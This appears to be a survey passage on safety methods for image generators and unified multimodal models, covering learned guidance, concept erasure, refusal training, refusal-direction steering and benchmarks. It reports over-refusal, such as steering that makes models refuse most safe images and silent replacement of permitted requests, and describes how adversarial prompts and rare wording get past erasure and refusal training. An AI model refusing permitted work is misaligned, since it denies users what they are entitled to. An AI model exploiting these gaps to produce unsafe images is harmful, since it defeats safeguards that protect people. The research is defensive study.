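Early estimates of the finished picture are poor. Han and Lee use CLIP to compare the estimate at each of 50 steps with the final result. Similarity passes 0.90 only by step 15, counting down from 50, when 70% of the steps are done. The estimates are therefore most reliable when few steps remain to change the picture.

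**The safety probe.** Checking an estimate properly is slow because it requires decoding the estimate into pixels and scoring it with two classifiers, NudeNet (weighted 40%) and OpenAI's moderation service (60%). Han and Lee recorded 5,000 sampling runs and used them to train the probe, a small network of 0.4 million parameters that predicts the combined score $\hat s_t$ directly from the compressed estimate. The probe missed 4% of the cases that the two classifiers labeled unsafe, and 6% once the policy had begun to change the runs.

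**The action.** The policy acts at every fifth step, nine times per image. It receives summary statistics of the noisy image and of the predicted noise, the probe's score and the step number, and it keeps a memory of earlier steps. Its output is a single number $a_t$ between 0 (do nothing) and 1 (push as hard as allowed). The push applies only where the user's prompt is itself pulling toward unsafe content. Write $\Delta^c=\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing$ for the prompt's direction and $\Delta^u=\epsilon_u-\epsilon_\varnothing$ for the unsafe one. For each number $j$ in the image,

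$$d_j = \begin{cases}\operatorname{sign}(\Delta^u_j)\,\min(|\Delta^c_j|,|\Delta^u_j|) & \text{if the signs agree and } |\Delta^u_j|\ge 0.05,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the corrected prediction is

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon^{\text{base}} - \kappa\,a_t\,d, \qquad \kappa = 3,$$

where $\epsilon^{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary guided prediction. Suppose $\Delta^c_j=0.4$ and $\Delta^u_j=0.2$. With the usual guidance strength of 7.5, the prompt contributes $7.5\times0.4=3.0$. A push of $a_t=0.5$ subtracts $3\times0.5\times0.2=0.3$ and leaves 2.7. If $\Delta^u_j$ were $-0.2$, the program would subtract nothing. Since $d_j$ is never larger than $\Delta^c_j$, even the hardest push removes at most $3/7.5$, or 40%, of the prompt's pull in a single step. The method weakens a request without ever reversing it.

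**The reward.** After each action the policy earns

$$r_t = \lambda_s(t)\,(\hat s_{\text{before}}-\hat s_{\text{after}}) - 0.001\,a_t^2 - 0.05\,\lVert z_t - z_t^{\text{base}}\rVert^2.$$

The first term pays for lowering the probe's score, and its weight $\lambda_s(t)$ rises from 0.1 to 1.0 because later estimates are more reliable. The second term charges for pushing at all. The third charges for moving away from $z_t^{\text{base}}$, the image that the unmodified step would have produced. With these weights a full-strength push costs only a thousandth of a point, so the third term probably does most of the restraining. The finished image $x_0$ earns a further

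$$A(x_0) - U(x_0) + 0.5\,S(x_0,c),$$

where $A$ is an automatic rating of beauty, $U$ the unsafe score from the two full classifiers, and $S$ the match between the picture and the prompt $c$.

Han and Lee trained on 1,400 unsafe I2P prompts and 1,400 ordinary captions. They tested on 647 other unsafe prompts and on adversarial versions of them. The table shows the share of images flagged for Stable Diffusion 1.5. SAFREE is a newer guidance method that filters both the prompt's vectors and the image as it forms.

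| Method | Unsafe prompts | Adversarial prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 41% | 49% | 14.4 |
| UCE (erasure) | 23% | 30% | 16.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 23% | 20% | 18.8 |
| SAFREE | 21% | 20% | 17.1 |
| Learned policy | 21% | 17% | 15.8 |

On plain unsafe prompts, the policy ties with SAFREE, although a second table in the paper puts its figure at 19%. The two classifiers that score this test also supplied the training reward, which could make the policy look safer than it is. Q16, a classifier not used in training, flagged 20% of the policy's images and 23% of SAFREE's. The policy therefore still has a small lead in safety, and its advantage in image quality is clearer.

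The policy also leaves many unsafe images in the output. Han and Lee drew batches of 25 images and averaged the highest unsafe score in each batch. This average fell from 0.95 to 0.68, still above the 0.5 at which an image counts as unsafe. Someone who makes 25 images from similar prompts should expect at least one that the classifiers would flag.

The researchers tested the system's parts by removing them one at a time. Without the reward after each action, the flagged share rose to 31%. Without the reward for the finished image, safety barely changed but FID rose to 18.4. Removing the policy's memory raised the flagged share by only about three points. Acting at every sixth step instead of every fifth reduced the number of interventions only from nine to eight, but raised the flagged share from 21% to 34%. Han and Lee attribute this to unsafe content forming and spreading between checks.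 Whatever the cause, a developer who changed the number of sampling steps would have to tune the system again.

The probe learns from two classifiers, so the method misses the unsafe content that they miss. It also pushes against only one unsafe direction, which may not be enough for a prompt that mixes several harms.

### Why autoregressive generators need other methods

Guidance methods of this kind work because a diffusion model works on the whole image at every step. An autoregressive model has only the patches generated so far, and a single patch of skin or red color is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. When Han, Gong and colleagues applied Safe Latent Diffusion to LlamaGen, an autoregressive generator, the number of nude body parts fell only from 269 to 233. Many erasure methods can't be applied to models like LlamaGen at all, because they edit cross-attention layers, which these models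 lack.

Plain fine-tuning is possible but crude. When LlamaGen was fine-tuned to produce safe images for unwanted prompts, it began to produce meaningless pictures whenever a prompt included the unwanted concept. The concept "Van Gogh", for example, includes portraits and starry nights as well as a style, and the training damaged all of them.

Visual Contrast Exploitation (VCE) first builds pairs of images that differ mainly in the unwanted element, much like the pairs that Liu and colleagues use. LlamaGen generates images of the unwanted concept. A multimodal model then describes everything in each image, identifies the unwanted elements and writes a new caption without them. LlamaGen generates the second image of each pair from that caption.

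The training is again DPO, adapted to tokens. Let $y^+$ and $y^-$ be the token sequences of the safe and unsafe images, $|y|$ the number of tokens in a sequence, and $\tilde x$ the prompt after randomly dropping some of its words. $p_\theta$ is the probability that the trained model assigns to a sequence, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the probability from a frozen copy:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid\tilde x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid\tilde x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid\tilde x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid\tilde x)}\right).$$

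The important change is dividing the summed log-probabilities by the number of tokens. Standard DPO uses the sum, so in an image of 576 tokens, a shift of 0.01 per token adds up to 5.76. Training collapsed with sums but stayed stable with averages. Dropping words from the prompts forces the model to rely on the difference between the pictures instead of memorising particular phrases, so the erasure also covers prompts that only hint at the concept.

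VCE reduced the number of nude body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts from 269 to 46. A rival method that edits the model's internal signals during generation left 47, but 34 of those were exposed female breasts, compared with 5 of VCE's 46. Erasing one concept with VCE can also damage others, to varying degrees. With deer erased, a classifier still recognised 97% of the other animals and vehicles in the test, but with horses erased it recognised only 62%. The training also works on diffusion models, and on FLUX.1 it lowered the number of nude body parts from 605 to 190.

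*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) changes a different part, the codebook that turns token numbers into visual patterns. It is designed for unified models, and it uses their ability to read images. The model draws pictures from a set of prompts, judges for itself which ones are harmful, and rewrites the offending prompts into safe ones. For each of $n$ pairs of prompts, the program collects the codebook vectors of the tokens that the model used, $F_i^u$ for the unsafe prompt and $F_i^s$ for the safe one, and averages the differences:

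$$E = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(F_i^u - F_i^s).$$

Averaging cancels the accidental differences between pictures and leaves what the unsafe ones have in common. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding a matrix's main directions, extracts the $k$ strongest directions of $E$ as the columns of a matrix $V_k$. The program then removes those directions from every entry of the codebook $W$:

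$$W^{\text{proj}} = W\,(I - V_kV_k^{\top}),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If the harmful direction were simply the first coordinate, an entry $(3,4)$ would become $(0,4)$.

This cut also damages harmless pictures. The match between images and ordinary captions fell from 30.5 to 26.1 on CLIP's scale. A second stage repairs the codebook by fine-tuning it on safe images:

$$W^{\text{safe}} = W^{\text{proj}} + \Delta\,Q.$$

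$\Delta$ is the learned correction, and $Q$ removes any part of it that would restore the harmful directions. The match recovered to 30.2. The team repeats both stages with 100 more pairs each time. The share flagged for sexual content fell from 12.8% to 6.6% after one round, 4.6% after two and 4.1% after three, then stopped improving. A single round with 300 pairs gave 4.7%.

On the smaller Janus-Pro model, with 1 billion parameters, the flagged share of I2P images fell in all seven categories, for instance from 12% to 4% for sexual content, from 39% to 21% for violence, from 25% to 17% for illegal activity and from 53% to 32% for shocking content. Reductions were similar for VILA-U, Emu3, LlamaGen and OmniMamba. The team also tried editing Janus-Pro's weights directly, which left more sexual content (7.5%) and raised FID from 68.8 to 92.1, compared with 70.7 for the new codebook. The weight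 edit lowered the model's score on a test of image understanding from 29.1 to 26.7, while the codebook left it at 29.0. However, Janus-Pro reads images through a separate encoder and doesn't need the codebook to understand them, so the codebook's score is less impressive than it looks. A model that uses the same tokens to interpret and generate images would be a harder test.

Letting the model label its own images saves human work but limits what training can fix, because harm the model misses never enters $E$. Its labels matched human labels on 78% to 91% of images, depending on the category. Adding human labels lowered flagged hate speech from 12% to 10% and fraud from 17% to 14%, but made little or no difference for pornography, which the model already recognised well.

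### Cost, quality and what comes back

The table lists the four approaches to diffusion models. The FID values in the last two rows come from Han and Lee's study and can be compared with each other. Those in the first two rows come from two other studies that used different sets of images, so they can be compared only within each row.

| Approach | Cost | FID, before and after | Harms tested | Flagged with adversarial prompts |
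|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure (ESD) | 1,000 training steps, nothing per image | 14.5 to 13.7 ($\eta=1$) or 17.3 ($\eta=3$) | Nudity; later seven categories | 21–43% |
| Preference training | About 2 GPU-hours per category, or 18 for SDXL; nothing per image | 69.8 to 71.0 | Seven categories | 7–12% |
| Guidance (strongest setting) | No training, a third prediction per step | 14.4 to 18.8 | Seven categories | 20% |
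| Learned intervention | 20,000 training runs, extra work per image | 14.4 to 15.8 | Seven categories | 17% |

No study here compares preference training directly with the learned policy. A rough comparison is possible because Liu and colleagues and Han and Lee both tested Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with I2P prompts. It cut the share of flagged images by 47% in Liu and colleagues' test and by 44% in Han and Lee's, which suggests that the two tests are about equally hard. Preference training cut the share by 69% and the policy by about half. On this evidence, preference training seems the better choice for a developer who can retrain the model, while the policy suits an operator who can't change the weights. Both teams worked with text-to-image models, so it is unclear whether their results would hold for a hybrid unified model such as BAGEL.

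Gandikota and colleagues call erasure permanent because a user who downloads the model can't simply leave it out, as they could with guidance or an attached policy. Liu and colleagues recommend merging their LoRA into the weights before release for the same reason. However, an erased model can still generate images of the concept. When Liu and colleagues gave ESD four sets of adversarial prompts, between 21% and 43% of its images were unsafe, compared with 43% to 67% for the unmodified model. The edit had mainly blocked the usual way of asking for the concept and left much of it in the weights. Preference training was more effective, with 7% to 12% of images unsafe.

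Prompts can only bring out what the edited weights still contain. Further training, even on harmless pictures, could add to what the weights contain, as it did in Friedrich and colleagues' filtered models.

### Replacing an image silently or refusing openly

Suppose a nurse asks for a drawing of a breast examination, which the policy allows, but the generator treats it as nudity. If a chat model refused the request, the nurse would see the refusal and could rephrase or complain. A generator changed by erasure or preference training instead draws a clothed patient without explanation. The nurse may conclude that the model is bad at drawing, or may not notice the change.

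Liu and colleagues trained the same generator to answer unsafe prompts in three ways and compared the results. Two were visual refusals, a black image and a warning sign on top of the unsafe picture. The third silently replaced the unsafe picture with the paired safe one.

| Trained response to an unsafe prompt | Images flagged | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 21% | 85.4 |
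| Warning sign | 16% | 70.0 |
| Paired safe picture | 7% | 71.0 |

They conclude that image generators need a different training target from language models, which developers train to refuse. The evidence against the black image is strong, since it did worse than the paired safe images on both measures. A safe picture with the same layout shows the model exactly which details to change, while a black rectangle trains it to discard everything. The evidence against the warning sign is weaker, because the target still contained the unsafe picture underneath, so a model that learned it imperfectly would draw the unsafe picture and leave out the sign. The warning sign also did no damage to ordinary pictures, and its FID was slightly better than that of the paired safe images.

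Zhang and colleagues argue against refusing prompts because a clear yes or no helps an attacker find a filter's limits by trial and error. Their system, Disciplined Diffusion, therefore always returns an image. It first compares the prompt with its nearest neighbours in a collection of harmful and harmless examples. If the prompt looks harmful, the system generates the image without showing it, divides it into patches and disturbs each patch in turn. It marks the patches where this makes the image less similar to the harmful examples, then blurs the marked area. This removed 96.7% of detected nudity on the I2P prompts, the best result among the methods they compared.

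However, a blurred patch also shows an attacker that something has been hidden. The advantage for honest users may be greater. If the system mistook the cake knife on the birthday card for a weapon, the woman would still get her card, with the knife blurred, and would know that something had been hidden.

Silent replacement also makes mistakes harder to count. An operator can log refusals and review a sample of them, but if the model draws a clothed patient instead of the requested anatomical drawing, the result looks like any other finished image. To find the mistake, the operator has to compare the image with the request. Developers of text-to-image models have had little choice about this because those models don't output text, but a unified model does and can refuse in words.

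## How is a model taught to refuse an image request?

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples that pair unsafe requests with short text refusals and acceptable requests with replies that comply. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, trained Janus-Pro on a very small set of 110 unsafe and 110 safe prompts. They paired every unsafe prompt with the reply "I cannot generate images of harmful content", followed by a token that ends the reply, and every safe prompt with a sentence beginning with "Sure", followed by a token that starts an image.

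Training minimizes the next-token loss. With $x$ as the request and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ as the tokens of the desired reply, the loss for one example is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Only the reply counts toward the loss, so the model does not learn to write unsafe requests. Suppose that before training, the model starts its reply to an unsafe prompt with "Sure" 95% of the time and with "I" 1% of the time. The "I" in the desired refusal then adds $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$ to the loss. Once training has raised its probability to 90%, it adds only 0.1. The probabilities of all possible first tokens sum to 1, so the probability of "Sure" is then at most 10%. After "I", the model is very likely to write the rest of the refusal, because all 110 refusals in the training data were identical.

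Without the safe examples, a model that refused everything would achieve the lowest loss. The choice of safe examples also affects what the model learns. If every unsafe prompt contains the same word and the safe prompts are about unrelated subjects, the model can classify every example correctly by detecting that word. It can't do this with close pairs, such as a knife cutting a cake and a knife held to someone's throat, because the word "knife" appears in both prompts.

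### Why the model has to answer in text first

The next token in a Janus-Pro reply can be either an ordinary word or the token that starts an image, so refusal training can make the image-start token less likely.

Janus-Pro's standard image mode removes this competition because the program inserts the start-of-image token itself. The first token the model generates is already part of a picture, so it cannot begin with a refusal, even if its weights still favour one by nine to one. Harmon, another unified model that Aerni and colleagues studied, always outputs an image, so they could not train it to refuse in this way. A text-to-image diffusion model likewise has no step for writing text.

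A written refusal is also useless if the surrounding software generates the image anyway. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, found that some unified models' interfaces produce an image even after the model has declined the request in text. The operator has to make sure that a refusal stops image generation.

### ChatGPT in front of DALL·E 3

When OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023, users talked to GPT-4, which turned each request into a detailed prompt for DALL·E 3. GPT-4 could refuse a request by not writing the prompt. OpenAI also added lists of blocked terms and separate classifiers to check the conversation and the finished image.

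One of OpenAI's tests shows how much GPT-4's refusals helped prevent images of public figures. The company took 500 early-trial prompts that it had found likely to produce such images and ran them through the complete system.

| Outcome | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image component refused, for example through its output classifier | 29.0% |
| The system produced an image without a public figure | about 36.5% |
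| The system produced an image of a public figure | about 0.7% |

ChatGPT let about two-thirds of the prompts through, and the other safeguards dealt with nearly all of those. OpenAI does not report how many of the refused prompts would have produced a public figure, so some refusals may have been unnecessary.

Many of the harmless images probably came from rewriting, since GPT-4 could also change a request and then comply with it. In one example, it 
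replaced LeBron James with "a professional basketball player" in a prompt for a picture of him as a jockey, so the user got a picture that didn't show the person they had named. This resembles the silent replacement that erasure and preference training produce, but rewriting changes the text of the prompt, which an operator can log and compare with the original.

A language model that receives requests before the image generator does can apply what it learned from refusal training as a chat model, and the developer can update it without retraining the generator. But anyone who reaches the generator directly gets no refusal from the language model. OpenAI's testers used DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and the API, and the company notes that the two sometimes had different safeguards and could give different results.

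### One model that can reply in words or pictures

A unified model receives the whole conversation and any uploaded images, so in principle it could refuse a harmful edit even when the prompt alone looks harmless. But a model that can interpret an image does not necessarily use that ability when deciding whether to generate one.

Shi and colleagues tested this with impossible requests instead of harmful ones. A typical request is to dry out "the third pond from the left" in a picture with only one pond. The model should explain the problem and draw nothing. The test has 1,050 pairs, each with one possible and one impossible request that share an image or an instruction. In the maze pairs, for instance, both requests use the same instruction, but a single blocked cell makes the second maze unsolvable.

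None of the eight unified models refused more than 1.7% of the impossible requests, even though the researchers counted a written refusal as a refusal when the model still produced an image. The researchers also read the reasoning that five of the models wrote before drawing. Each of the five went ahead without mentioning the problem in at least 96.8% of its replies to impossible requests. Some replies described ponds that were not there, and others quietly changed the task to drying the only pond.

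Reminding models that they were allowed to refuse had uneven effects. The reminder raised BAGEL's refusals of impossible requests from zero to 55.0%, while BAGEL's success on possible edits fell from 36.8% to 34.7%. UniREdit-BAGEL, a version of BAGEL that is much better at editing, still refused only 5.2% of impossible requests. Putting a separate vision-language model in front of an image model, much as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3, caught more impossible requests, but refusals were still unreliable and the edits got worse.

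Training on pairs worked much better. Shi and colleagues taught a version of BAGEL to explain whether a request was possible, then either draw or end its reply. The model refused 93.0% of the impossible requests and only 0.8% of the possible ones, without any reminder. It also completed 74.3% of the possible edits, compared with 68.4% for the best of the eight other models, and never drew an image after refusing.

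These results show that refusal training can also work in a hybrid model such as BAGEL without necessarily making it worse at drawing. They are weaker evidence about safety, because an impossible request conflicts with the picture, which the model can detect by looking carefully, while a harmful request may be easy to draw and conflict only with a policy. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of refusals in models that answer questions about images, therefore labels refusals for lack of evidence and refusals for safety separately. A model could learn to give one kind of refusal reliably without getting better at the other.

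### A generator trained to return a safe picture

A generator that cannot write text can still learn to respond to an unsafe prompt with a safe picture, as in preference training. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this "refusal supervised fine-tuning". It leaves the main generator unchanged and trains a separate inpainting model, which fills in a masked part of a picture. During the last sampling steps, another network, the auditor, marks any region that appears to show nudity or violence, and the inpainting model redraws that region.

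The refusal training used about 2,000 images, half showing nudity and half violence. The auditor masked the unsafe part of each image, and language models wrote a safe description of the scene. The inpainting model filled the masked area from that description, and the result became the training target once a person had approved it. During training, the model received the original unsafe prompt, because in use it would receive whatever the user had typed. It had to learn to draw something safe, such as clothing, even when the prompt asked for unsafe content.

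The loss is the usual error in predicting noise, with a weight for each noise level:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[w(t)\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,m,\tilde z_0,p)-\epsilon\big\rVert^2\Big],\qquad w(t)=\frac{\min(\mathrm{SNR}(t),\,5)}{\mathrm{SNR}(t)}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the safe target with noise added, $m$ the mask, $\tilde z_0$ the picture with the masked part removed, $p$ the unsafe prompt, and SNR the ratio of signal to noise. Dhoot and colleagues say that the weight emphasizes nearly clean images, where details such as clothing take shape, but the formula as printed gives those images less weight. The weight is 1 where signal and noise are equally strong and about 0.05 where the signal is 99 times stronger.

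A further stage of training uses images with only a label, safe or unsafe, and no paired target. Let $g$ measure how much better the model reconstructs the masked region than a frozen copy does, and let $\delta$ be a running midpoint between the average $g$ for safe images and the average for unsafe ones. The loss is

$$L = \log\!\big(1+e^{-50\,s\,(g-\delta)}\big),$$

with $s=1$ for safe images and $s=-1$ for unsafe ones. If $g-\delta$ is 0.02, the loss is 0.31 for a safe image and 1.31 for an unsafe one. The model thus learns to get better at reproducing safe images and worse at reproducing unsafe ones.

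This loss doesn't specify what the model should draw in place of unsafe content. In early experiments with a related loss, the model filled the masked regions with plain blue patches. Later versions smudged the body. The team added penalties for this kind of damage, and the model eventually learned to draw clothes. When the team skipped the refusal fine-tuning, the model kept smudging the body, which suggests it needed examples of good replacements as well as labels.

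When the auditor flags a region, the system generates five possible repairs. It accepts the best one only if it blends in and matches the prompt well enough, and the auditor scores it as safer than the original. If no repair qualifies, the system continues with the original image, which may be unsafe. A language model that refuses and ends its reply, by contrast, produces no picture.

Dhoot and colleagues tested the system with sets of adversarial prompts on several generators. The attack success rates they discuss in detail are these:

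| Generator | Without GuardPaint | With GuardPaint |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, one prompt set | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, another prompt set | 7.00% | 1.79% |
| SDXL | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| FLUX.1, one prompt set | 8.25% | 6.99% |
| FLUX.1, another prompt set | 4.25% | 2.44% |

The system cut attack success by about three-quarters on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but by only 15% to 43% on the newer generators. The inpainting model is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so its repairs have to be converted before another generator can use them. On FLUX.1, early repairs sometimes became blurred or incoherent because the generator partly overrode them.

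The rates without GuardPaint come from an existing benchmark, not from new runs, so differences in set-up could account for some of the smaller gains. The team also did not measure attack success without the refusal fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much that training contributed. The whole system is also limited by its auditor, which missed 22% of the nude images in its own test, because the inpainting model cannot repair what the auditor doesn't flag. The auditor can also be too strict. One of the paper's example repairs starts from a prompt for a painting of a nude Greek statue, although the labelling rules for the auditor's training data count classical nudes as safe.

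The repairs are slower than a written refusal, which takes only a few tokens. With up to five corrections per image, adversarial prompts took an average of 32 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 136 seconds on FLUX.1.

### Does the model refuse the idea or only the word?

Refusal examples contain particular words, but the developer wants the model to refuse requests for the same content in other words too. Aerni and colleagues tested whether refusal training generalises to other wording, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. They first used 50 photographs to teach Janus-Pro to draw feet in response to a rare expression with fewer than ten search results. They then trained it to refuse requests for feet, using examples that contained the ordinary word and its variants but not the rare expression, to imitate a developer who does not know that the expression exists.

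The team ran the whole procedure three times with different random seeds and changed only the language backbone's weights. They then sent each model four requests for feet, two using the ordinary word and two using the rare expression, and sent each request 512 times.

On average, the three models refused 89% of requests with the ordinary word and 24% of those with the rare expression. They never refused requests for other subjects, such as a bench. Two of the models never refused the rare expression, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. All three were trained with the same recipe, so a developer who trained only one model could have got either result. A developer who did not know the expression would have had no reason to test for it.

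The trained models could also still draw recognisable feet when the team used Janus-Pro's standard image mode, which starts the image without waiting for a written reply. Refusal training had changed how the models replied without removing the concept of feet. It also did little harm to ordinary drawing, as the score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, fell only from 0.74 to 0.73.

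Aerni and colleagues attribute the missed refusals to what they call modal aphasia, in which a unified model can draw something it cannot describe. In another experiment, they trained Janus-Pro and Harmon to draw 600 fictional people from their names. The models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories, but did little better than guessing when asked about them in words. ChatGPT with GPT-5 showed a similar gap with famous film posters. Its written descriptions failed 45% of the checks, while its drawings failed about 6%. If the same thing happened in the refusal experiment, Janus-Pro had learned to draw what the rare expression refers to without connecting the expression to the word "feet" in text, so it did not refuse requests that used the expression.

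A simpler explanation is that 110 examples about one word are too few to teach a model to refuse an unfamiliar phrase. A text-only model might fail in the same way. To tell the explanations apart, the researchers could have asked the trained models to explain the phrase in words, but they report no such test. The run that refused about 72% of the time suggests that the model could at least partly connect the phrase to the word.

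A high refusal rate on familiar wording does not guarantee that a model will refuse the same content under another name. The experiment cannot show how common such gaps are in commercial systems, because Janus-Pro has only 7 billion parameters, the refusal training covered a single concept, and the researchers had planted the unusual association. A larger model with more varied training might connect the unusual name with the content it was trained to refuse. It would probably also have an output classifier, which could recognise feet in the picture whatever word the prompt used.

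### Strengthening refusals inside the model

Refusal training changes the weights, but researchers can also make refusals more likely while a model is running. They do this by changing its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For a given layer, they record the activations for requests the model refuses and for requests it answers, and average each group. The difference between the averages is the refusal direction:

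$$d = \mu_{\text{refuse}} - \mu_{\text{answer}}.$$

*AlphaSteer* (2025) describes the basic method, which shifts the model from complying toward refusing by adding a multiple of this vector to the activations. The method needs no further training, only examples of requests the model already refuses.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction found with text alone also works when the input contains an image. This would be useful because unsafe text is easier to collect than unsafe images. Steering with this direction raised refusals of unsafe images, but often of safe ones too. At one layer of Gemma 3, it made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. The researchers found that adding an image moves the activations toward refusal, whatever the image shows.

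*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a blank image changed how often five models refused harmless requests. In three of them, the internal refusal signal moved in the same way. In the other two, the signal did not change, so a single direction does not capture everything that leads a model to refuse.

D'Incà and colleagues' method, MARS, corrects for the presence of an image by subtracting $\mu_{\text{neutral}}$, the average activation for randomly coloured images with no content. With $\hat d$ as the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the rule amounts to

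$$\bar h = \begin{cases} h + r\,\hat d & \text{if } (h-\mu_{\text{neutral}})\cdot \hat d > 0,\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The size of the push, $r$, is the distance from the corrected activation to the nearer of the two group averages, which keeps the result in a region that the text examples cover. Suppose the neutral images average 3.0 along the refusal direction, a holiday photograph measures 2.6 and a violent picture 3.5. Both pictures look like candidates for refusal until the correction subtracts the neutral average, leaving −0.4 and 0.5, so MARS pushes only the violent one. MARS does this at a single layer, which it chooses using text examples and the neutral images, and while generating the reply it steers only the first token.

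D'Incà and colleagues asked five models to caption safe and unsafe images. The table shows how often the models refused before and after MARS, and their accuracy on MMMU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning about images.

| Model | Safe images refused | Unsafe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1% to 1.3% | 18.2% to 43.3% | 39.8% to 39.8% |
| Molmo2 | 0.1% to 7.3% | 0.2% to 68.1% | 50.1% to 50.1% |
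| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5% to 10.3% | 11.2% to 70.4% | 51.3% to 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1% to 2.2% | 14.2% to 78.5% | 50.8% to 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1% to 0.6% | 22.9% to 51.1% | 50.8% to 38.2% |

Refusals of unsafe images rose sharply in all five models, although none of the examples used to find the direction contained an unsafe image. Without the correction for neutral images, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. The side effects varied by model. InternVL 3.5 refused one safe image in ten, and Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its accuracy on MMMU, which is a large loss for a model that people use for ordinary work.

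The captioning test also counts every refusal to describe an unsafe image as a success, even though a content moderator or a blind user may have a good reason to want a violent picture described. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I am sorry", so the figures do not show whether the model refused for safety reasons.

All five models received images but replied only in text. No published study appears to have shown that a refusal direction found in text makes a unified model decline to draw. This could plausibly work in a model that replies in text first, because steering the first token would affect whether the reply becomes a refusal or a picture. But refusal directions do not always transfer between kinds of model. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a direction that strongly affected refusals in diffusion text models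 had no effect in an autoregressive one. If the software starts the image itself, as in Janus-Pro's standard image mode, there is no written reply for the direction to influence.

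## Does safety training for one task carry over to the others?

Developers do most refusal training in text, often before a model learns to generate images. They would need to do it only once if a unified model applied that training to every form of harmful request. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this by giving models harmful requests across seven tasks. UniSAFE, published in March, compares different ways of asking for the same harmful result. Uni-SafeBench, published in April, also compares unified models with the language models they started from.

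### The same harmful picture, requested in four ways

To build UniSAFE, Lee and colleagues expanded short names for harms, such as "knife attack", into targets that each describe the harmful picture or text a user might want. They then wrote one request per task for each target. For example, a picture of one person threatening another in a kitchen becomes a text-to-image prompt, an edit to a photograph, a combination of two images and a four-turn edit. The target stays the same across tasks, so any difference in the results comes from the form of the request or from how well the model handles that form.

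The 781 image targets produce 3,124 requests. Another 1,226 targets describe harmful text, and each appears in three tasks, which give the model text, an image, or both. That adds 3,678 requests, for a total of 6,802. Three multimodal models judged every output, and the team averaged their verdicts. The table shows attack success rates in percent for six of the 15 models tested. A dash means the model's released code doesn't support the task.

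| Model | Text-to-image | Editing | Composition | Multi-turn editing | Text from text | Text from an image | Text from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 26.5 | 36.0 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | – | 60.2 | 54.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 | 44.3 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| BLIP3-o | 61.6 | – | – | – | 47.7 | 47.5 | 44.7 |
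| Janus-Pro | 64.1 | – | – | – | 50.3 | 22.6 | 36.3 |

Harmful requests to the two commercial systems generally succeeded more often when they involved more context. GPT-5 produced the harmful picture in 26.4% of cases when the whole request was in the prompt and in 34.8% when it had to combine two images. Gemini produced harmful pictures more often in editing and multi-turn editing than in text-to-image generation, but not when combining images. Lee and colleagues argue that filters that check one input or one turn at a time miss harm that appears only when the inputs or turns are combined.

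Open models show the opposite pattern. OmniGen2's rate of harmful output falls from 55.8% for text-to-image to 17.4% for multi-turn editing. Lee and colleagues found no working safety filter in any open model they tested, and they suspect that these models often fail to follow complicated instructions and draw something harmless by accident. If so, OmniGen2's rate would rise as it got better at editing.

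### How much of the gap between text and images is real?

GPT-5's attack success rates are 26.4% to 34.8% for image output and 5.5% to 12.7% for text output. Lee and colleagues conclude that image output is more vulnerable in nearly all models. However, some of the gap could come from differences in the content requested, because the four image tasks share one set of targets and the text tasks use another. Cybersecurity, privacy and economic harm appear only among the text targets, and legal rights only among the image targets.

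Averages also depend on which tasks a model supports. Only three open models could do all seven tasks, and all three had a lower average rate for images than for text: Nexus-GEN (32.6% for images and 42.5% for text), OmniGen2 (36.1% and 37.2%) and UniWorld-V1 (42.4% and 46.8%). They perform poorly on composition and multi-turn editing, which lowers their image averages.

The judges may also have exaggerated the gap. People rated a sample of outputs on the scale the judges used, where 0 is a refusal, 1 a harmless output, 2 a moderate risk and 3 a high risk. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the average ratings of people and judges had a correlation of 0.96. A high correlation means that the two largely agree on which combinations are riskier, but one group can still be more lenient about a whole kind of output. Averaging the published ratings over the image tasks and over the text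 tasks gives:

| System | People, images | People, text | Judges, images | Judges, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.27 |
| Qwen | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.67 |

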